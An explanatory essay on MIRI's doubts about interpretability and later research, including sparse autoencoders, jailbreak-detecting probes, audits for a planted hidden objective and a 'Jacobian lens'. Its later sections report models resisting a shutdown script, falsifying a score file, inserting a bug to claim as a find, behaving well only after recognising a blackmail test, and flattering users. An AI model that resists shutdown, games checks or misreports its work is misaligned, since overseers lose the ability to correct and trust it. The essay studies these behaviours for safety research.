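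3. The tools give people such a deep understanding of this alien mind that they can use it to do the aiming.

He was sceptical about all three. He expected interpretability to be a "force-multiplier" that would make some other plan for the hard problem more effective once somebody had one. He thought current work was consistent with never reaching the more ambitious targets.

Soares thought inspection was unlikely to solve alignment, but he described how it might, so he did not claim that only a theory of agents could. Someone more optimistic about his three conditions could accept his whole analysis and put all their effort into reading networks. The third condition, however, requires something much like a theory, because understanding a mind well enough to redirect it means understanding what its goals are, where it stores them and what happens when somebody changes them.

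In another of the conversations, about a plan called eliciting latent knowledge, Soares explained why he doubted the first condition. Under this plan, engineers would train a second system to report what the main AI knows, so that it could warn them as soon as the main AI began to consider deceiving them. He asked readers to imagine someone who scans animals' brains throughout evolution. This observer does well for a long time and works out most of the visual cortex. Then one species develops language and abstract ideas, and the tools that could show what an animal was seeing are no use for reading its thoughts about topology.

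If the second system instead keeps up with the first, Soares pointed out, it must be able to understand a powerful alien mind. That probably makes it powerful too, and people then have to make sure that it reports honestly. Yudkowsky had raised a similar worry in 2013 about readouts that depend on the AI's own account of itself. Both objections apply more to tools that are themselves clever AIs than to a person reading weights, but nobody expects people to read the weights of a very large network without help.

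Soares was warmer about the work of John Wentworth, a researcher who suspected that which concepts are useful is largely an objective fact about the world. If so, a person, a chemistry textbook and an alien machine should all end up with some version of "diamond", and someone who understood the mathematics of such concepts could find "diamond" inside the machine. Soares doubted that this would work, but he cheered the proposal because, if it succeeded, it would solve a real part of the problem. People could identify a concept in a way that survives changes in how the AI pictures the world, which is the first step towards pointing the AI at that concept. He and Fallenstein had posed nearly the same problem in 2014, about a system that is meant to make diamonds but thinks in terms of quantum physics. In an exchange Soares imagined between them, Wentworth admits that he is mostly working on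 something else, and Soares replies with a sad face. In 2022 Soares still most wanted a theory, one that would make inspection work on minds that nobody has met yet.

### Why back a long shot?

Soares returned to the subject in spring 2023, writing in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that interpretability was some of the best research for improving humanity's odds that could be approached "incrementally and by a large number of people". People at MIRI gave, or at least implied, several reasons for supporting research that they didn't expect to be enough, and these reasons have different consequences.

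Soares's explicit reason was that many people can help with interpretability. A network has millions of parts, and one team can study how it handles brackets while another studies how it stores the names of cities. Each team can use the other's results without studying the whole network. MIRI's theoretical work was harder to divide, because Soares expected some confusions to clear up only after others had. But he added that interpretability also requires vision and genius.

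Another reason for supporting interpretability is that outsiders can check whether it is making progress. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky complained that the safety field could not tell real progress from fake, so a billion dollars would mostly produce noise. In a later essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares wrote that a team could give evidence that it understood an AI by writing by hand a small program that does something only a trained network could do before, or by predicting a strange failure before anyone had seen it. An outsider could judge either claim without sharing the team's theory. MIRI's own secret programme had no such test, and for years nearly all the evidence of its progress was its members' feeling that they were less confused. Passing a test does not prove that an explanation is right, though. Nanda and colleagues' account of the addition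 network passed unusually strict tests, but other teams later revised part of it.

Soares said that growing the field was important, and a field that newcomers can contribute to needs some way to tell whether their work is good. He did not explicitly give checkability as his reason for supporting interpretability.

The last reason is that MIRI's leaders saw nothing better. In 2021 Yudkowsky praised Olah by comparison with what he called a vast desert of other work, most of which looked to him fake, pointless or predictable. He had no programme of his own to recommend. If someone had then found a promising route to a theory of agency, this reason would have lost most of its force, but the other two would not have changed. Public praise for interpretability may therefore not show whether MIRI's leaders had changed their minds about networks, because people can praise a long shot in the same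 way whether they have come to think its chances are good or support it only because everything else has failed.

### The dispute over secrecy

Soares's main point in the spring 2023 post was that some interpretability research might have to become secret, because researchers who understand how AIs work may find ways to make them more capable. He thought the field was not yet close to insights that would do this significantly, and he didn't want to hinder its growth by closing it. But if it ever succeeded enough to make a difference, he expected it to lead to serious improvements in capability before it saved anyone, so he thought it would have to go private before that happened. He proposed a network of people in different organisations who promised not to use what they learned to make AI more capable, and who shared it freely with each other.

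He presented this as a trade-off for researchers to judge for themselves. He wrote that anyone who wanted people to keep quiet about their AI insights should start with the capabilities work happening in the open, long before interpretability. He also admitted he had no good solution. Publishing could in principle improve the odds of surviving AGI even while bringing it closer, but he suspected that in practice it didn't.

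One commenter thought the problem was more fundamental than leaks, because the ability to steer a powerful AI is itself a powerful capability. Suppose researchers studied how an AI's values could survive rapid self-improvement, and did so in a tiny closed world for safety. A technique that worked there would also help someone reckless who was trying it outside. Another commenter, who had no better idea, suggested that researchers "go dark" once they felt they were making progress, and accept that the work would go more slowly. They would use confidentiality agreements, lists of trusted people and perhaps a forum off the public internet.

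The best objection was that Soares had pictured the research as a search for insights, when it also involves making tools. Secrecy does limited harm to a search for insights, because a small group can keep a big idea to itself and still use it. But tools get good because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small things. The commenter's example was PyTorch, free software that many researchers use to build neural networks. The commenter would rather AI be six months further ahead in five years, with tools that let everyone easily look inside their models, than have neither the extra progress nor the tools.

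Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much time is left. If AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, 54 months with good tools seem quite likely to be better than 60 months without them. If it would arrive in one year, the six months are half the remaining time, and the tools would hardly be ready. Yudkowsky and Soares both thought that AGI might be close. In a 2021 note on his timelines, Soares wrote that he wouldn't be all that shocked to learn that some group was already on the brink of it, though he allowed that the news might take two, ten or twenty years.

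The evidence that interpretability makes AI more capable was thin. One commenter knew of only two papers on language models in which it had, both recent and from the same laboratory, and thought that most advances came from tinkering with designs and keeping whatever worked. But tinkering gets expensive as models grow, so researchers might look elsewhere for ideas. Another commenter said interpretability had no track record of improving either capability or safety. A third feared that if only cautious people held back, those left leading the field would be people who prefer to share and who think that making AI more capable will align it automatically.

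Elliot Mckernon discussed the question in July 2023 in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, which he wrote for the research group Convergence Analysis, based on Justin Shovelain's ideas. He agreed with Soares that the risk was real and neglected. One of his examples was DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which found a better balance between a language model's size and the amount of its training data, and led directly to a stronger model. The study is poor evidence about interpretability, because DeepMind's researchers got their result by training many models and measuring the errors, which doesn't require looking inside any of them.

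His other, better example is that two papers on improving AI cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a main motivation. An induction head is a part of a language model that continues repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in a text and "Mrs" appears again, the head looks back to what followed it last time and makes "Dalloway" more likely. Researchers found these heads by looking inside networks, and other people then used the discovery for a different purpose.

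Mckernon suggested ways to lower the risk without closing the field. Researchers could study what an AI values instead of how it plans, since a company can use knowledge of an AI's planning to improve that planning. They could make networks readable to people but not to other AIs, because an AI that understands itself could improve itself. He thought work as specialised as Nanda's study of addition was unlikely to be dangerous. One argument he gave against leaving the field was that companies have commercial reasons to do the work anyway and may do it with less care. But he suspected that commercially minded researchers already vastly outnumbered the safety-minded ones, so it would make little difference if the cautious ones left.

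Induction heads also show how hard Soares's timing would be to follow. Researchers are supposed to publish until they get close to something dangerous and then stop, but the people who find a mechanism can't always tell what others will do with it. MIRI avoided this problem in its 2018 programme by keeping nearly everything private from the start, which meant outsiders couldn't learn from its failure. The kind of network Soares wanted would lose less, because it would include critics in several organisations, although all of them would have agreed to keep the same secrets.

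### A science of minds, and the first real test

In the essay about AI as a science, Soares explained why he thought improvements in capability would come first. He wrote that people who work on mechanistic interpretability, and others who study modern AIs by experiment, are building "an important foundation stone" for a future science of artificial minds. But he expected them to find that a trained network works through a mess of hacks and coincidences, like an old program that runs thanks to decades of forgotten fixes. He thought it was easier to see that such a mess is wasteful than to see how to direct it toward a goal.

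Soares thought that alignment would always be catching up, because findings that make a network more capable are easier to act on than findings that it is guided by the wrong thing. Suppose a researcher finds that a network looks up the same fact in two places and that the two answers sometimes clash. She can remove one of them and have a more accurate network by next week. If she also finds that the network is guided by what tends to get a high rating, and not by what helps the user as its makers wanted, she may have no idea how to change that. A company in a hurry will use the first discovery and put the second in a report.

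Soares presented this as a prediction. One commenter disputed that understanding and building are separate activities. In a popular version of the Wright brothers' story, they worked out how to steer an aeroplane before they gave it power. The commenter replied that they had mostly worked on making a better glider, found that much of the accepted aerodynamics was wrong, gathered their own data, and could solve the steering problem only once the glider was good enough. If AI is like that, people can't learn to control it without making it more capable. Soares might well agree and take this as a reason to stop.

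The last obstacle in Soares's essay bears most directly on whether inspection could replace theory. Suppose a country wants to make Bob its dictator. It first has him pretend to be dictator of his town and watches whether he abuses the power. The test is unreliable because Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up, and he has never had to choose whether to order the army to intimidate parliament. Similarly, engineers can read an AI's mind in simulations, but they can't observe it with a real chance to overpower everyone until it has one.

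Someone with a good enough theory of cognition could try to close the gap by predicting what state the AI's mind would be in if it had that option, producing a similar state in the laboratory, and observing what the AI does. But this test depends on the theory being right about an untested case. Newton's mechanics made accurate predictions for two centuries, yet someone who relied on it to send a spacecraft to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. The only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as an error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

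On Soares's account, inspection supplies the data, and a theory is needed to extend conclusions from the laboratory to the dangerous case. In 2014 he and Fallenstein had asked for a mathematics of ideal reasoning, whereas the theory he described in 2023 was an empirical science of the minds engineers had made, with interpretability as one of the main ways to develop it. Inspection now served one purpose of agent theory, finding out how a mind works, but he still thought people needed a theory before they could trust a superhuman system.

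He wrote that calls for a pause to allow more time for alignment research were too weak, and that people should "stop entirely" and find a way around the problem. His fallback was to make AI a science again. He recommended other routes to a good future, such as copying human minds into computers. Muehlhauser had pointed out in 2013 that such a copy would itself be mostly a black box. Presumably the attraction is that people could rely on their long experience of human beings instead of on interpreting the copy.

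### From research to a halt

Soares made a related argument in an online comment. He didn't think anyone had a workable plan for what to do when tests for dangerous abilities or transparency tools showed that a system was dangerous. He predicted that developers would optimise against their transparency tools, carry on despite the danger, or realise they were in serious trouble and slow down drastically. He would much rather see immediate work on strict limits on what people could build with current methods, and on starting alternative methods. The alternatives didn't have to compete with the largest systems, but he hoped they would compete with what individuals could do on home computers.

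That last condition explains how he could return to an idea that had already failed once. Christiano had objected that faster rivals would overtake a safe but slower kind of AI. If governments limited the rivals, a slower method would need to beat only what hobbyists could do in secret. MIRI's search for new foundations had relied on a careful company getting a long lead, and in his comment Soares replaced that lead with a legal limit. He mentioned copying human brains here too, as a route people might have to take. Another participant still guessed that ordinary interpretability research did more good than harm, but was very uncertain about this and more confident that slowing down was good.

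In January 2024 MIRI said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Later that year it stopped supporting its agent foundations team, so it had given up both in-house work on the theory and the hope of a readable replacement for gradient descent. The move to policy follows naturally from the argument about detection and repair. If tools can show that a system is dangerous but nobody can fix it, their usefulness depends on whether people are willing and able to stop, and MIRI turned to persuading them to do so. MIRI's leaders had also become more pessimistic about the time available, so this may not have been their only reason.

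Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, makes the case to general readers for a halt. It describes modern AIs as grown rather than crafted, which is close to the remark by Olah that Amodei quotes. The opacity argument hasn't changed much since the story of the tanks. Trainers select for the behaviour they can see, and many different systems could produce that behaviour.

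Christiano had earlier objected to this kind of argument because engineers can shape an AI's training deliberately, which he thought made animal breeding a better comparison than natural selection. He thought that if people carefully bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, they would probably succeed up to the present limits of human ability and plausibly far beyond them. A MIRI staff member, who was speaking for himself and isn't a technical researcher, answered that breeding shapes only what the breeder checks. He gave the example of tigers. Deer can't easily tell orange from green, so tigers evolved to be hard for deer to see while remaining bright orange to people. He added that people "can't just look directly at the code" of a trained network and see what it is for. He also recalled that when someone online claimed interpretability researchers were working on the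 problem, the researchers replied that they were hopelessly behind.

A critic in the same discussion agreed that the situation was terrifying but thought the argument was bad. The critic said there is evidence that training tends to find the simplest function that fits the data, so it is misleading to suggest that countless strange systems are all equally likely. They thought people should worry about which simple function their data picks out. The staff member thought the tendency toward simple functions was real but not strong enough to remove the problem.

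Interpretability could bear on this dispute by showing which kind of function a network has learned, at least in systems that researchers can already read, and by letting trainers check things they used to miss. But if trainers then penalise whatever the new tools reveal, they select for networks whose problems are hard to detect even with those tools, as Yudkowsky warned in 2022.

### Two readings of the record

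In 2006 Yudkowsky was already writing about neural networks that nobody understood, and in 2008 he rejected AI built out of hand-written facts and rules. Some commentators nevertheless think he changed his mind about what kind of AI to expect. One wrote that before 2022 he seemed to have shared the illusion of the people who tried to build hand-written AI, but that by 2025 he plainly believed the threat came from giant inscrutable matrices. This commentator argued that any intelligent system has to weigh a great many uncertain pieces of evidence, such as the pixels of a picture, and give its answer as probabilities, so it will inevitably be something like a giant matrix. Yudkowsky did admit to some surprise, saying in the 2021 discussion that it had been very unpleasant to learn how little complexity in a system's design was enough to make it general.

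Soares opened the spring 2023 post by saying that he had "historically been pretty publicly supportive of interpretability research" and still was. His "full-throated" endorsement of July 2022 supports this claim for the period just before the post. Such support is harder to find in earlier years. He did not discuss reading trained networks in his 2018 post on MIRI's new research, or in December 2020 when he announced that this research had largely failed.

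One reader of the 2021 discussion objected when others took Yudkowsky's remarks about Olah as an unconditional endorsement, since he had praised the direction of the work but expected it to fail. Most of what MIRI's leaders said in the following years was similarly qualified. They wanted more people to do interpretability research, but didn't expect the results to arrive in time or to be enough if they did.

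## What interpretability research has found since

Soares and Yudkowsky formed their doubts about interpretability when its clearest successes were on tiny models, like the one-layer network that adds modulo 113. Researchers have since applied their methods to commercial language models. The results help test MIRI's doubts about whether people could learn to read such models in time and whether reading them would be enough to make them safe.

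### More concepts than neurons

In image networks, researchers sometimes found a single neuron that stood for one thing, such as a wheel. When Amodei and Olah started Anthropic and studied language models, they found that most neurons responded to many unrelated words and concepts. They attributed this to superposition, in which a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across several neurons.

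Two neurons can hold three concepts this way. On a graph with one neuron's activity on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical, "dog" might push the point in the direction (1, 0), "court" in the direction (−0.5, 0.87) and "tax" in the direction (−0.5, −0.87). All three change the first neuron, so nobody can tell from that neuron alone which concept is present. Even with both neurons, the point (2, 0) could mean "dog" at strength 2, or "dog" at strength 3 with "court" and "tax" at strength 1 each, since both add up to the same point. Someone who assumes that only a few concepts are active at a time will choose "dog" alone.

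A sparse autoencoder applies this assumption on a large scale. It is a second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It takes *x*, the list of numbers at one point inside the language model, and converts it into a much longer list *f* in which most entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. In one common version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in *f*)

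where *x̂* is the rebuilt list and λ is the price of each active entry. Researchers call the entries features. They collect the texts that make a feature active and give it a name, or ask another AI to do so.

Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, including one that responded to hedging or hesitating and another that responded to genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic's researchers could also trace some steps of reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

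Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare an autoencoder's features with. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than the artificial ones, but the result is a reason not to trust a feature just because it has a plausible name.

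### Harmful prompts and question marks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda runs, had also put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team tried to find out whether the method was useful for anything. They reasoned that if it was going to help with hard safety problems one day, it should already do some practical job as well as simpler tools. The job they chose was to detect, from the activations of a model called Gemma, whether a user was asking for something harmful. They went about it like this:

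1. They collected 4,046 prompts for training and another 1,014 to check the result. Some were harmful requests hidden inside a jailbreak, which is a piece of text meant to get round a model's safeguards. Others looked harmful but only asked, for instance, how many words a nasty sentence contained.
2. They fitted a linear probe to these examples. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high.
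3. They built rival detectors that could use only one feature, or a few, from a sparse autoencoder.
4. They tested all the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

The linear probe did better than its rivals on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the opposite, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidents of the training data. The probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one at least 99.9% of the time, even on unfamiliar prompts. Detectors that used a single feature couldn't fit the training examples, and those that used about 20 could but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. A linear probe fitted to the autoencoder's rebuilt activations got roughly 5% of unfamiliar pairs wrong, compared with 0.1% or less for one fitted to the originals, so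 the autoencoder had discarded useful information.

Smith and colleagues were unsure why. The autoencoder might have learned the relevant concepts badly, or "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of basic concepts, since it depends partly on the judgement of whoever labels the examples. One critic thought the experiment had tested a broader idea, not specific to autoencoders, that a detector generalises better when it depends on a small set of sensible concepts. The critic doubted there had ever been much reason to expect this.

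Autoencoders did help the team in one way, by exposing a flaw in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones turned out to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. This was the same kind of mistake as in the tank story, but this time somebody caught it by reading the network's activity. The researchers weren't sure they would have noticed it with probes alone, unless they had gone through the data by hand. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods matched autoencoders at spotting this kind of accident too. They wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

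The success of the probes helps anyone who wants to monitor an AI with little computation. However, a probe learns from examples that people have labelled. That works for harmful requests, because people can collect thousands of them and agree on how to label most. Labelling is much harder for a goal that nobody has seen in an AI before, which is the case MIRI worried about. Autoencoders were appealing because they might find things nobody had thought to look for, but they have done badly at this so far.

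### Nanda settles for less

Smith and colleagues decided to put less effort into improving sparse autoencoders and guessed that their field had over-invested in them. This was part of a larger change of mind for Nanda. In May 2025 he wrote in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that he did not expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". Two months later he gave an interview to Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Wiblin reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious version of the field, in which people deeply and reliably understand what an AI is thinking, "probably dead". Nanda thought the obstacles were too great to overcome before competition pushed companies into deploying AIs as capable as people.

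He still saw value in the field. He had once thought interpretability had a low chance of being hugely important, and now thought it had a high chance of being moderately important. If researchers could detect 90% of the concepts a model was using 90% of the time, he thought that would be a great help alongside other safeguards, each catching some of what the others missed.

How much each layer adds depends on whether the layers miss the same models. Suppose, hypothetically, that inspection misses 30% of dangerous models and behavioural tests miss 20%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of dangerous models get past both. If every dangerous model that passes the behavioural tests also passes inspection, 20% get past both, and inspection adds nothing. Nanda's plan requires the misses to be close to independent. Yudkowsky would expect a sufficiently capable system that passes the behavioural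 tests to get past inspection too.

One of the team's investigations shows the kind of work Nanda came to favour. A model solving maths problems had interfered with a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and suspected that the model was confused, because it had been told to finish the problems and couldn't do so if it was shut down. When he instructed it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance fell to zero. Nobody had to examine the network's internals, which Nanda called slightly embarrassing for his more elaborate techniques.

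In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* formally announced that the team would stop trying to reverse engineer whole models. It would instead choose problems that mattered for making AGI go well and measure progress on practical tasks. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell when it was being tested. In that research, steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's activations, had worked better than more complex methods.

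The researcher who led the work on the addition network ended up close to MIRI's pessimism about fully understanding neural networks. He reached this view because of disappointing experiments rather than an argument about the nature of agents, and he disagreed with MIRI about the value of partial understanding.

### Amodei's race and a planted objective

Amodei reached a more hopeful conclusion from much of the same research. In his 2025 essay he wrote that Anthropic aimed to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and argued that every advance in interpretability improved its odds of winning. He wanted companies to spend more on the research. He also wanted the United States to restrict chip exports to China, because American companies with a lead of one or two years might use some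 of that time to work on interpretability.

Part of his optimism came from an exercise that applied Olah's idea of auditing to a language model. One team at Anthropic planted a fault in the model, and several other teams had to find it. Marks and colleagues published this research in 2025 as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, and Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. During training, companies often use a second AI, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model to believe that reward models had certain biases, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. It learned to pander to those biases and to hide this from users. The auditors had either black-box access, meaning they could only use the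 model from outside, or white-box access to its internals.

Amodei wrote that multiple teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively. This is better evidence than most demonstrations, because the auditors had to work out for themselves what was wrong. But Amodei didn't compare the teams that looked inside the model with those that only questioned it, so it is unclear how much the tools contributed. The exercise was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the auditors knew that somebody had deliberately introduced a problem and that it would be one a person could think of and describe.

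### The words a model might say

Gurnee and colleagues made the most striking claim for interpretability so far in a paper that Anthropic published in July 2026. They looked inside several Claude models for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it did.

At each layer, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, *h*, for each word or piece of a word in the text. At the last layer, a fixed table *W* turns this list into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the model is likely to continue with a high-scoring word. The researchers wanted to read *h* at the middle layers, where *W* doesn't work well. Their method has three steps:

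1. They calculate how a tiny change in each number of *h* would change the last layer's numbers, at that point in the text and at every later point. The result is a grid of rates of change, which mathematicians call a Jacobian.
2. They average these grids over 1,000 varied texts. The average, *J*, reflects what *h* generally tends to make the model say, without the peculiarities of one text.
3. To read a particular *h*, they compute *WJh* (leaving out a rescaling step) and list the words with the highest scores.

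In one test of a method called the Jacobian lens, researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens's list of words contained "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, though the sentence had nothing to do with arithmetic.

The researchers then changed the activations to check that the patterns helped produce the answers. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and "spider" appears in the list while it works out the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to separate questions about the capital, the language, the continent and the currency, so all four calculations used the same pattern.

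Only about 25 of these patterns were strongly active at once, and they accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Gurnee and colleagues compared this to global workspace theory, an account of the brain in which many specialised processes run unconsciously and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once.

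Anthropic was studying its own product, but it released the code, so others can try the method on models with public weights. It also invited comments from neuroscientists. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) noted in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly because of their questions. They had helped develop the theory that inspired the research, so they were well placed to judge the comparison but also had a stake in it.

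Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on the model with the planted objective. At the start of its answers, "reward" or "bias" regularly appeared among the top 25 words, even when the question was simply 17 times 23. Neither word ever appeared for a version without the objective, and an older method of reading the activations found neither word in the model that had it.

An auditor would find this harder to use than it sounds. The researchers counted those two words because they already knew the answer, and most of the other words in the list were ordinary, like "assistant" and "chat". Comparing the model with a clean version makes the odd words stand out, but nobody has a clean version of a model whose real goals are unknown.

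The lens is stronger evidence about feasibility than any earlier result on a large model. Shlegeris predicted in 2019 that powerful learned systems would be completely uninterpretable, and that prediction is too strong for these models. But the lens can't settle Yudkowsky's disagreement with Olah over alien concepts. Its output is limited to words from the model's own vocabulary, so if a network also uses concepts that no word matches, the lens will miss them or give the nearest word instead.

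### A bet about 2006

Yudkowsky had turned his pessimism about feasibility into a bet on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money. The question is whether, before 2027, people will be able to look inside a large language model and make out any useful pattern "whose semantics would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006". He chose 2006 as an arbitrary date before the rise of deep learning. On 9 May 2026, two months before Anthropic published the lens, the market's probability of a yes was 26%.

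Yudkowsky settles the question by his own judgement. He wanted some inkling of how language models do things no AI could do in 2006, such as talking like a person, which is an example on the question's page. Researchers had claimed to find where a language model stored the location of the Eiffel Tower, and had edited it so that the model gave directions to Rome. He didn't count this because programmers had been writing down facts like that for decades. He also wouldn't count a map of the world inside a model, or a statistical method that people already knew in 2006. The addition network would fail this standard even if it were a language model, because its trigonometry is centuries old.

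His Eiffel Tower example has needed correcting. Nanda told Wiblin that the edit had probably added a new fact strong enough to override the old one, rather than replacing it. If someone says "I love the Eiffel Tower" to such a model and then asks where Barack Obama was born, it may answer Rome.

People betting on yes could point to the Jacobian lens, since nobody knew in 2006 that a program trained to predict text would develop anything like a workspace. People betting on no have a stronger case under Yudkowsky's rules. The workspace contains familiar concepts such as "spider", and the theory behind the comparison predates his 2006 cutoff. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits Dehaene and Naccache with a 2001 paper on it. Yudkowsky most wanted an explanation of how a program can talk like a person, and Claude could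 still do that after researchers removed the workspace. That ability lies mostly in the other nine-tenths of its activity, which the lens doesn't read. Superposition might be a better candidate, since Amodei dates the basic idea to 2016. But he also traces it to older mathematics, and it describes how a network stores concepts rather than how it uses them.

A negative answer would support Yudkowsky's view that people still don't understand what is new about these systems. Inspection could still be useful for safety, because concepts familiar long before 2006 may be enough for people to spot a plan to deceive them.

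### Looking inside before release

AI companies test their models before releasing them and publish some of the results in system cards. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to cases from such tests. Their most informative case was a scenario that tests whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 will resort to blackmail. Acting as an email assistant, the model learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair.

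The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But before the model had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and in 71% of the runs it went on to write in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. After the researchers removed the patterns for about 30 such words, the model wrote this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

This model had a perfect score in ordinary testing, but researchers looked inside it and found that the score depended partly on the model recognising the test. MIRI had been predicting this kind of gap between good behaviour and good goals since the tank story. The experiment is also a rough version of the laboratory test that Soares had said would need a good theory of cognition. The researchers had no such theory. They removed the words that seemed relevant and hoped the altered model would take the situation seriously.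 In most of the altered runs the model still refused, often because it reasoned that blackmail was wrong.

Four other cases came from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. As it wrote the false numbers, the lens showed "manipulation". In another, it failed to find a bug in some code, so it decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed plans.

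In these four cases, auditors could find the misconduct without the lens by reading the transcript carefully. A falsified file is already good reason to worry, but the lens adds evidence that the model didn't falsify it by accident, which matters for deciding how to respond. The blackmail case is a better argument for considering inspection results when deciding whether to release a model, because the model's behaviour there showed no misconduct.

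Anthropic doesn't claim that the lens could show that a model is safe. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) calls it an imperfect tool, and Gurnee and colleagues warned that a well-practised bad habit might bypass the workspace, just as fluent Spanish does. In one test they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. Claude then named the wrong language but kept writing in Spanish. A model that had learned to write sabotaged code as automatically as it writes Spanish might show no sign of it in the workspace.

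Outside the companies, Christopher Potts of Stanford University strongly supports interpretability research but gave it little weight in near-term safety decisions. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave, and treat interpretability as a long-term investment for when those tests stopped working. He could not name a safety success for interpretability. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody had to look at the model's weights. Potts was writing before the work on the lens came out. The blackmail experiment is probably the nearest thing yet to the success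 he wanted, though it found a weakness in a test and did not repair the model.

Amodei expected examinations of a model's internals to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models. In 2025 he also thought it was too soon for governments to mandate these examinations, since it wasn't clear what a law should require of companies.

### Can readers also repair?

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people who could see a bad thought in a network would still not know how to replace it with a good one. Gurnee and colleagues tried something close to replacing bad thoughts with good ones. They thought that if a model reasons silently with concepts it is ready to talk about, then training what it would say if asked might change how it reasons when nobody asks.

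Researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, partway through 10,000 sampled tasks and asked it to reflect, for example on what the most honest course would be. They then trained it only on thoughtful answers to these questions, based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model summarised progress in 27 long transcripts in which an AI had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, from 0 for a full confession to 1 for passing off the fake as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. On 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to mislead the user, a similar score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. The model's internal representations of words like "honest" and "ethical" became more active, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

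This experiment partly answers Yudkowsky. The researchers chose a property to target, changed the model, found signs of the change inside it, and showed that the change caused the better behaviour. However, they used only one model and two tests, which another AI marked, and nobody knows whether the effect would hold in a system much more capable than its trainers.

The training also makes the lens less useful as a check. Amodei recommended treating interpretability like a hidden exam and being very hesitant to train a model on what the tools show, because they would then no longer provide an independent test. Gurnee and colleagues did not train on the lens's readings, but they did train what the model was disposed to say, which is what the lens measures. An auditor who later finds "honest" inside this model therefore learns less than she would have before the training.

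Nanda gave another reason to doubt repairs. Researchers who try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge often only suppress it, by adding something like an instruction never to mention Paris. Someone with full control of the model can usually recover the knowledge. In a sense, MIRI had the same fear about goals, that an attempt to remove one might only suppress it.

### Whose goal is "survival"?

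None of this research drew on MIRI's agent theory, including its work on logical induction and decision theory. Sparse autoencoders came from signal processing and the Jacobian lens from calculus. Researchers also drew on a neuroscience theory of how real brains work for the idea of a workspace. They have read a good deal of what happens in a language model without a theory of ideal reasoning. This counts against any claim that people must understand ideal agents before they can make progress on reading networks.

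Several of the experiments also worked without a definition of a goal, because the researchers supplied the goal themselves. Marks and colleagues had trained the objective into their model, so they could tell whether a team had found it. Smith and colleagues had labels marking which prompts were harmful. In the shutdown case, DeepMind's team needed only to know what would make the resistance stop.

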